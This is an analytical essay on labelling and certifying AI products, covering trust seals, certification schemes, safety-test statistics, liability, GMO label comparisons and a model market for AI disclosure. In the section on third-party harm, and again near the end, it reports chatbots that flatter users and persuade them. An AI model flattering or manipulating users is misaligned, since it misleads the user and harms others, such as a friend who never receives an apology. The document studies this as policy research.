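Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political chatbot had half as much influence when people could read its instructions, which included its methods. In the book-shopping experiment, people knew only that there would be some promotion. Perhaps people resist better when they can recognise a technique as it happens, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

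### Grades and trust seals

A graded label lets buyers compare products, so it might work better than a warning attached to all of them. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people advertisements for imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some carried a traffic-light label that combined seven criteria, such as privacy and safety, into one grade. People had more trust in products with higher grades, were keener to use them and put a higher price on them.

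Participants in Pfeuffer's study also judged products without a label about the same as products with a middle grade. In Grossman's theory of unraveling, buyers assume the worst about a seller who doesn't disclose quality. If they assume the average instead, then under a voluntary scheme makers of above-average products gain by displaying a grade, but makers of below-average products do better without one. Pfeuffer's result is therefore an argument for compulsory grades.

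People rate an unlabelled product lower when they are told it has no label. In a British survey of 846 people, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, described an imaginary AI system with or without a certificate of trustworthiness, then a second system without one. The systems sorted job or university applications, or recommended music or television series. On a seven-point scale, the certificate raised people's intention to use the first system from 3.40 to 4.04 and lowered their intention to use the second from 3.32 to 3.03. The description stated that the second system hadn't received a certificate, which shoppers would rarely be told.

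Other studies differ on whether such certificates raise trust at all. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults to rate AI systems before and after learning that the systems had a certification label. Trust rose by about 9 points out of 100 for uses such as medical diagnosis and hiring, and by about 7 for uses such as choosing music. The same people gave both ratings, so some may have raised the second because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who already trusted the institution that issued them.

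This exception could explain much of the disagreement. Scharowski and colleagues used the design of a real label from a Swiss non-profit foundation, and de Almeida and colleagues described a panel of experts applying criteria from the European Commission's advisers. Both studies gave people a good reason to trust the issuer. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports another explanation from the study by Wischnewski and colleagues, that a seal matters most for systems that people trust moderately. The Swiss results fit that explanation, since trust rose more where it started at 49 points than where it started at 67. But the British results don't, because the certificate worked about equally well for job applications and music.

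Trust often rose in these experiments even though none of the seals reflected a real test of the AI system. A developer could therefore gain as much from an easy certificate as from a demanding one, and would have an incentive to choose the easy one. Some people interviewed by Scharowski and colleagues worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

When users catch an AI system making mistakes, they may lose more trust in it if it is certified. OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, summarises research that found this effect for unreliable systems, because people had expected more of the certified ones. That would discourage false certificates where users notice the faults, such as wrong train times. It would do little about a chatbot's rare dangerous answers, which most users never see.

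### Schemes that already exist

De Almeida and colleagues note that no official AI certification label has international acceptance. The schemes closest to one cover different things.

| Scheme | What it covers | Form | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Trust Label, Switzerland | A digital service, such as a chatbot | Pass or fail | Outside auditors, then a committee of experts |
| CE mark under the EU's AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Pass or fail | For most uses, the provider itself |
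| Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, Singapore | Connected devices, such as routers and cameras | Four levels | The maker's declaration at the lower two levels, laboratory tests at the upper two |
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | AI developers | Letter grades | A panel of experts |

The Swiss label is based on 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. It doesn't measure how often the service's answers are right, and only 55% of the people in the Swiss survey thought it addressed their concerns about AI. Users can also understand its criteria differently from auditors. Of the 12 people interviewed, 11 understood "security" as the scheme did, but only 2 understood "fair user interaction" that way.

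The CE mark, familiar from toys and electrical goods, is a maker's claim that a product meets EU rules. High-risk AI systems will need it once the postponed requirements apply. Like the Swiss label, it doesn't show whether a system barely meets the rules or far exceeds them. A general-purpose chatbot usually won't need the mark.

Singapore's scheme is a better model for a graded label, since makers earn higher levels by passing harder tests and buyers can compare two cameras by their levels. But its tests check for weaknesses that let hackers into the device, so a camera could reach the top level even if its AI system often mistakes visitors for burglars.

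The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades whole companies. The highest grade in summer 2025 was a C+, for Anthropic. The grades cover things an ordinary product test would miss, such as a company's plans for controlling much more powerful systems. But they don't help a buyer choose between two products from the same company, and a company with good policies could still release a poor product.

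A parent choosing a chatbot can also look up Common Sense Media's risk ratings. None of the four schemes in the table publishes how often a given system gives dangerous answers, which is what a buyer would most need to know when comparing two chatbots.

### How a test result can mislead

Measuring rare dangers takes many tests. To be 95% sure that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in no more than 1 conversation in 10,000, a certifier needs about 30,000 test conversations, even if none of them produces a dangerous answer. This is because a chatbot with exactly that error rate would get through 30,000 conversations without a dangerous answer about 5% of the time. Someone also has to judge whether each answer was dangerous.

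The result applies only to the version that the certifier tested. The Swiss label lasts three years, with two audits in that time, while a developer may update a chatbot every few weeks. An update can make the chatbot safer on some subjects and more dangerous on others. Retesting every version would cost more, and retesting once a year would leave the label describing a version that is no longer available.

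Developers can also improve a score without improving the system. If they know the questions in advance, they can train the system on the answers. Even if the questions change each time, they can run the test repeatedly and publish the best result. If a medicine app gives a dangerously wrong answer to 2% of questions, it will make about 10 such errors on average in a test of 500 questions. The best of ten attempts will probably show around 5, so a buyer would think the app twice as safe as it is.

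Hidden gaming is hard for outsiders to detect. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) write in *Don't Trust the Process* that developers may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that companies limit outsiders' access on grounds such as trade secrets, privacy and security. Makers of other products have cheated in similar conditions. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to run their full pollution controls only during official tests.

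A careful certifier can prevent much of this. It can keep its questions secret and replace them often, publish every attempt, and test the version that the public uses without telling the developer when. Each precaution makes the label more expensive, which hurts small developers most, as certification fees do small farms. A cheap test that can only tell very good systems from very bad ones may still be worth having. In the lemons experiment, an imperfect score helped people considerably even when six of the ten systems were bad, though it did not clearly help when nine were.

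### Harm to people who didn't choose the system

Even a perfect test wouldn't make buyers pay for safety that mainly benefits other people, but they do seem willing to pay to protect themselves. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants bid for a label guaranteeing their data wouldn't leak. The average bid was close to what the protection was worth, and people who used the AI's personalised service bid more than that. Real labels can rarely guarantee so much, but the result suggests that people value their own safety when they understand what they are buying.

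Suppose a chatbot costs \$20 a month, and a new safety feature would cost \$2 a month per user. It would prevent 50 cents' worth of harm a month to the user and \$5 worth to other people, for instance by refusing to help with scams, so it is well worth its cost. But a user who reads a perfectly accurate label and cares only about their own risk will pay 50 cents for it, so the developer loses money by adding it. Some buyers also care about strangers, like the Italian wine drinkers who would pay more for fair treatment of workers. If users would pay 5% more for ethical reasons, about the most that French consumers accepted in one survey, that would bring in another \$1, still 50 cents less than the feature costs.

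A label could make matters worse by helping criminals choose a system. If a table showed how often each chatbot refuses to help write fraudulent emails, a criminal who wanted that help would pick the one that refuses least often.

Flattering chatbots also harm people other than their users. If a chatbot convinces a user that they were right in a quarrel with a friend, the user is pleased but the friend never gets an apology. Users prefer flattering chatbots, so some might take a label that reveals flattery as a recommendation.

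In other cases, someone other than the buyer bears the risk. For example, an employer chooses the software that sorts job applications, and the applicant can only accept it or apply elsewhere. De Almeida and colleagues showed that a certificate makes people feel better about applying through such a system. But the certificate gives the employer little reason to buy a fairer system unless enough good applicants refuse to apply through uncertified ones.

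### Hospitals, insurers and courts

People who think labels can still improve safety reply that a label can work even if shoppers don't read it, because it can inform a hospital that buys software for thousands of patients, an insurer that pays for accidents, or a court that decides who was at fault.

Large buyers can notice dangers that individuals miss. If a hospital's staff and patients have 100,000 conversations a year with a chatbot, a system that gives a dangerous answer in 1 conversation out of 1,000 will do so about 100 times, and a system ten times safer will do so about 10 times. The hospital can also demand test results before it signs a contract, and a developer who might lose the whole contract has a strong reason to supply them. Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient equipment, benefited from this kind of buying power. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal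 agencies to buy computers that met its standard, which immediately gave manufacturers a large customer.

Professional buyers also seem to want simple grades. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people who mostly worked with AI or computing and showed them labels modelled on the EU's energy labels for appliances. The labels graded AI models on accuracy and energy use, but not on safety. Many interviewees thought such labels would help less technical colleagues choose a model, though they disagreed about whether developers should be allowed to certify themselves. Five of the 16 had worked with at least one of the researchers, and people who volunteer to discuss AI labels are probably keener on them than most.

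Buyers use their buying power to protect only the people they have a reason to protect. A hospital has a reason to protect its patients because it faces complaints and lawsuits if it harms them. An employer has less reason to protect job applicants, because it may never find out that its software unfairly rejects good ones, and it bears little of their loss.

Liability addresses this more directly. If the developer in the earlier example had to pay for the \$5 of harm to other people, adding the safety feature for \$2 would save it \$3 per user each month. Users wouldn't need to read a label or care about strangers. Revised EU rules will treat software, including AI systems, as a product from 9 December 2026. For software that goes on sale after that date, a developer can be liable for injuries caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless, and the injured person needn't be a customer. The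 rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but would not compensate someone for a job they didn't get.

A developer facing such claims will probably want insurance, which gives its insurer a financial interest in knowing which systems are safe. If an untested chatbot costs an insurer \$5 per user in claims and a well-tested one costs \$2, the insurer can charge less for the tested one and will want to know whether the test is reliable. Similarly, in the 1890s insurers paid for early electrical tests by what became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they had insured. Its mark still appears on American appliances and protects buyers' neighbours as well as the buyers themselves.

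Insurers set prices from past claims, and a new AI model has none. A fault in one widely used model could also cause thousands of claims at once, whereas a fire in one house rarely spreads to the rest of the city. An insurer might respond by charging every developer a high price or by refusing cover, and neither would reward a developer for having a safer system.

Courts have trouble too, because an injured person has to connect the harm to a particular system. The victim of a scam, for example, may never learn which chatbot wrote the message. If judges accept a certificate as proof that the developer took enough care, developers will aim for the certificate, and courts will overlook any carelessness that the test fails to detect.

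A company also can't pay more in damages than it has. A developer with \$50 million that causes \$5 billion of damage can pay for 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to prevent harm on that scale. For harms that large, a government would have to require the test before the system goes on sale.

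## What food labels predict for AI, and where the comparison fails

Europe's AI labelling duties are four months old, so forecasts of their long-run effects have to rely on older cases, usually GMO labels. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded TrueMedia.org to fight political deepfakes, made this comparison in GeekWire in 2026. He expects opposition to AI-made content to follow the same course as opposition to GM food, starting loudly and declining slowly until the product is everywhere and few people mind.

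Etzioni's three reasons are that people can't tell the products apart, AI content costs almost nothing to make, and voluntary labels serve the minority who care. The Non-GMO Project, which runs one such label for food, has verified more than 50,000 products. Etzioni points out that GM soybeans grew on 96% of American soybean land by 2025, up from 17% in 1997, and that the share of Europeans worried about GMOs in food fell from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019.

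The European figure weakens his conclusion, because the supermarkets that had dropped GM food didn't bring it back even after worry about it fell by more than half. Only America fits the forecast, and GM varieties already dominated crops such as soybeans and sugar beets there before a national label existed.

AI looks closer to the American case, though for a different reason. GM food vanished in Europe largely because a few supermarket chains refused to stock it. The nearest equivalents for AI content are the big platforms, and they have mostly promised the opposite. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), YouTube says that disclosing AI doesn't limit a video's audience or earnings, and Spotify says that responsible disclosure is no reason to rank a track lower. Steam also kept selling labelled games, which grew to about half of new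 releases. If the platforms reversed these policies, the European case would become much more relevant.

### Where the comparison holds

GM ingredients and AI use are both hard to check, and regulators struggle to check even easier facts. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares laws that make developers describe their training data with American nutrition labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI notices will probably be less accurate than the vitamin figures on food labels, because laboratories can measure vitamins but nobody can reliably measure how much of a novel a chatbot wrote.

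People also hold strong opinions about both bioengineered food and AI without knowing much about them. Nelson (2024) argues in *A First Amendment Failure* that much of the American public doesn't know what "bioengineering" means. With AI, people often misjudge how much of the work a machine did. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) cites evidence that readers who see a bare "AI-generated" label believe a headline less because they assume no human was involved. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment in which 433 people rated posts about food safety and disease. The AI label lowered their trust in the true posts and raised it in the false ones, so it can't simply have made them more cautious.

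Companies can often avoid both kinds of label, too. Food companies replaced beet sugar with cane to avoid GMO labels, and a European publisher can avoid an AI label by having an editor review an AI-written article and take responsibility for it. The review is cheaper than changing an ingredient, and it leaves the AI text in place. *More Human or More AI?* notes that readers still want to know where such articles came from.

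Other makers accept the label. Agri-Pulse's *USDA's decade-long struggle on GMO labeling lands in Trump administration's lap* reports that "bioengineered" notices are now common on American food. Some makers label more than they need to. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, they began listing it on more products, according to Shen and colleagues, because they were unlikely to be punished for over-reporting.

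### Where it fails

| Point | GM food | AI | Consequence for labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Sugar from GM beets is identical to other sugar | AI can make a product noticeably better or worse | Buyers' own experience can outweigh the label |
| Spread | Common in processed food, rare in fresh food | May reach nearly every product made on a computer | A notice stops separating one product from another |
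| Degree | A threshold, such as 0.9% by weight | Anything from a spell-check to a whole novel | One notice covers very different products |
| Use | An ingredient | Also a service that advises and persuades | Buyers need to know the system's instructions as well as its origin |
| Risk | No evidence of harm from GM food | Differs greatly between systems | One notice hides the difference buyers most need to see |

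The comparison is weakest on quality. GM crops mainly benefited farmers, so a shopper who avoided them gave up little except a lower price. Avoiding AI can mean giving up a better product. Buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's game auction bid more for games designed by AI alone and rated them as more creative. The human designers, who were creative professionals, had predicted before seeing the AI's ideas that its games would sell for 17 cents less than their own. Sellers who make the same mistake will overestimate the market for human-made work.

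AI used as a service has no parallel in food, because ingredients don't follow instructions that a label could disclose. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes an experimental market in which experts used AI systems to advise customers who couldn't judge the advice. When customers could see the objective each expert had given the system, they chose experts who hadn't given it a selfish one, and honest experts earned more. Without a transparency rule, that advantage disappeared. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's law on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsor. They add that regulators would have to audit what companies disclose about their chatbots' purposes, since companies could lie.

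### A market of 100 buyers

A small model with invented numbers shows how these points affect prices and sales. A hundred people each want one copy of an illustrated children's book. The AI version costs \$6 to produce and the human-made version costs \$10. Certifying that no AI was used adds \$1 a copy, and printing an AI notice costs almost nothing. Competition keeps prices equal to costs.

Eighty buyers don't care how the book was made. The other 20 are averse to AI. Fifteen of them would pay up to \$6 extra for a human-made copy, and five would pay up to \$12 extra. All 20 would still buy the AI version if they had no choice. For now, every maker obeys the rules.

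| Regime | AI version | Human-made version | Who serves the averse buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 100 sold at \$6 | None sold | Nobody |
| AI-free certificate only | 80 sold at \$6 | 20 sold at \$11 | Certified makers |
| Compulsory AI notice only | 80 sold at \$6 | 20 sold at \$10 | Any human maker |
| Both | 80 sold at \$6 | 20 sold at \$10 | Any human maker, without a certificate |

With no label, human makers can't prove their claim, so nobody pays them \$10. A certificate solves this for \$1 a copy. If every AI-made book carries a notice, buyers can infer that a book without one is human-made, and the certificate is unnecessary. This saves the averse buyers \$20 in total. But if five of the other 80 buyers mistake the notice for a warning and switch to the human-made book, each pays \$4 extra for no benefit, and their \$20 loss cancels the saving.

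The notice is also the same for all uses of AI. Suppose an illustrator sketches with AI and then paints by hand, which lowers the cost to \$8, and the 15 milder objectors would pay \$5 more for this book than for the wholly AI one. Buying it would leave them \$3 ahead, compared with \$2 for the \$10 book. But it carries the same notice as the \$6 book, so they can't tell the two apart, and the illustrator has no reason to make it. A certificate that allowed limited AI use could make this book viable at \$9.

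Now suppose a tenth of the AI makers leave off the notice and charge \$10, making \$4 on each copy. Of every 100 books on the shelf, 80 use AI and 8 of those have no notice, so AI books make up 8 of the 28 books without a notice, or 29%. The milder objectors value a 71% chance of a human-made book at about \$4.29, just enough to justify paying the extra \$4. They would stop paying it if more than a third of the books without a notice were AI. They would rather have a reliable certificate at \$11, so having both labels helps when makers cheat.

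### When 95 products in 100 use AI

Next, the AI version gets cheaper and costs \$3. A certified human-made copy now costs \$8 more than an AI one, and an uncertified copy costs \$7 more. The 15 milder objectors switch to AI, which brings its share to 95%. (An improvement in the AI version worth \$3 to every buyer would have the same effect.)

Most objectors pass up the \$10 human-made book even though their opinions haven't changed, because they save \$7 and give up something they value at \$6. Falling sales of non-AI products would therefore be poor evidence for Etzioni's claim that people lose interest.

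The table shows what happens to the averse buyers at both stages if a tenth of AI makers hide their AI use.

| Regime | AI in 80 of 100 products | AI in 95 of 100 products |
|---|---|---|
| No label | All 20 buy AI | All 20 buy AI |
| Certificate only | 20 buy certified at \$11 | 5 buy certified at \$11 |
| Notice only | 20 buy unlabelled at \$10, and about 6 of them get AI | All 20 buy AI |
| Both | 20 buy certified at \$11 | 5 buy certified at \$11 |

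The notice fails at 95% even though makers cheat no more often than before. About two-thirds of the unlabelled books use AI, so even the five most determined buyers would pay only about \$4 extra for one, less than the \$7 it would cost them. Widespread AI use therefore leaves the people who most wanted the notice unable to use it, which is worse than the notice conveying little information.

Certification survives, but only barely if its costs are fixed. Suppose certification costs \$20 however many copies it covers. With five copies, that adds \$4 to each, raising the price to \$14, which is \$11 more than the AI version. The determined buyers would pay up to \$12 more, so they would stop buying too if the price of the AI version fell below \$2.

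### What should happen, and what would refute it

Some of the distrust should fade as AI becomes normal. Dibia cites research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust writing they believe to be AI-generated mainly where AI and human writing are mixed. If so, the penalty for a label should be largest in a mixed market and shrink once people assume that nearly everything involves AI. Steam is consistent with this, since the penalty there hadn't shrunk in two years and half of new games are still unlabelled. Wang and colleagues found that an AI label made a news article seem slightly less accurate. If this explanation is right, a similar experiment among readers who take AI use for granted should find a smaller drop.

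Misplaced trust in unlabelled content is likely to last longer. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, expects people to scroll past labels much as they click through cookie banners, while still assuming that anything without a label is real. He wants regulators to make platforms measure how often this happens. No long-running study has yet tested the first prediction. The second has some support, since Höltervennhoff and colleagues found more belief in false claims shown with human-made pictures. An experiment would refute it by showing that people are no more likely to believe unlabelled falsehoods in a feed where only some AI images have labels than in a feed with no labels.

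AI disclosure labels should reduce sales most where buyers can't try the product and can easily choose another, and hardly at all where they can try it. Chen and colleagues propose a sharper test by asking whether reliable disclosure matters most for works that people like and believe a human made. The model also predicts that the market for certified human work will shrink as AI gets cheaper or better, unless dislike of AI grows as well.

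*Dream machine* (2026) forecasts the reverse, with "human-made" becoming a luxury label as "hand-made" did after industrialisation. It cites a finding that 76% of consumers think it extremely important to know whether a real person created something, and campaigns by Dove, Lego and Polaroid that stress human work. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* also mentions a possible countermovement. However, surveys overstated the premium for non-GMO food, and brand campaigns mainly show what advertisers believe. A luxury market could still exist for a few buyers like the five in the model. The luxury forecast would look right and the model wrong if certified books took more than about 15% of sales in a genre where AI books were much cheaper. That share would be well above organic food's 6% of American food spending.

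AI should bring more small firms into creative markets even where they have to label their work, because it cuts their costs by more than the label cuts their sales. Steam's figures fit this so far, although they can't show how many more developers would have entered without the rule. Existing creators may still lose. In the theoretical model in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026), compulsory disclosure on a platform always lowers creators' total profit. The prediction about entry would be wrong if the number of new small sellers fell after labels became compulsory, relative to similar markets without that rule.

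Large companies may instead come to dominate certified markets. The Regulatory Review's *Understanding the Meaning Behind USDA's Organic Label* (2025) reports the writer Morath's argument that companies sought organic certification for a competitive advantage, which diluted the standard and left large corporations dominating the market. Small family farms still hold over 40% of American organic land, so the argument is only partly right even for food. Large companies should dominate AI-free certification only if fees are flat and the standard is loose. This prediction would be wrong if a certifier had flat fees and a loose standard but its small members still made most of the certified sales after five years.

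Under-declaration should grow as AI improves, because a maker of good AI work has more sales to lose by admitting it. In Wu and colleagues' model, creators can work without AI, use it openly or hide it. In their illustrative case, the platform takes 30% of revenue and its detector is right 60% of the time. If AI halves the cost of production, their formulas imply that nobody hides their AI use until AI output is about 1.3 times as good as human work. Above about 1.9 times, the platform stops fining anyone, because punishing good AI work reduces its revenue, and work made without AI disappears.

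Those thresholds depend on the harsh assumption that an AI label halves the average work's value. The raw Steam figures show a gap of that size, but there was no loss in the game auction. A smaller loss would make creators more willing to disclose. Lawmakers also wouldn't relax fines just because AI work was good. But when detection is poor, a fine has to be large to work.

When omitting a notice brings a heavy fine and displaying one loses few sales, makers will probably over-label instead, as they did with sesame. A market could therefore have too many notices on ordinary products and too few on the best AI work. Auditors could test this by inspecting the working files of a random sample of products. If penalties stayed the same, the prediction would be wrong if makers of successful products hid AI use no more often than makers of unsuccessful ones, or if hiding became rarer as AI improved.

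A notice that says only "AI" should have no effect on whether users choose safer systems. Chilean cereal makers could remove a warning by cutting sugar, but developers can't remove an AI notice by making a chatbot safer. EU law made visible notices compulsory for chatbots in August 2026, which offers a test. The prediction would be wrong if chatbots with fewer dangerous answers gained users faster in the EU than in comparable countries without the rule, or if developers improved safety faster for products sold in the EU. The test would be hard to run because developers often sell the same chatbot worldwide and no public register compares chatbots' error rates.

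Labels that warn of harm could work better than labels that only disclose AI use, if someone can act on them. LeeYouk cites work by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels warning that a post might mislead discouraged sharing more than labels saying only that AI had made it. But a warning may protect nobody if people keep using the system. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warnings about a chatbot's flattery lowered trust in it without weakening its influence, and they caution that such labels could give "a false sense of protection". Published test results should therefore improve safety only where a buyer, such as a hospital, can switch suppliers. If hospitals could compare the error rates of rival systems and still kept buying the more dangerous ones at similar prices, even that limited expectation would be wrong.
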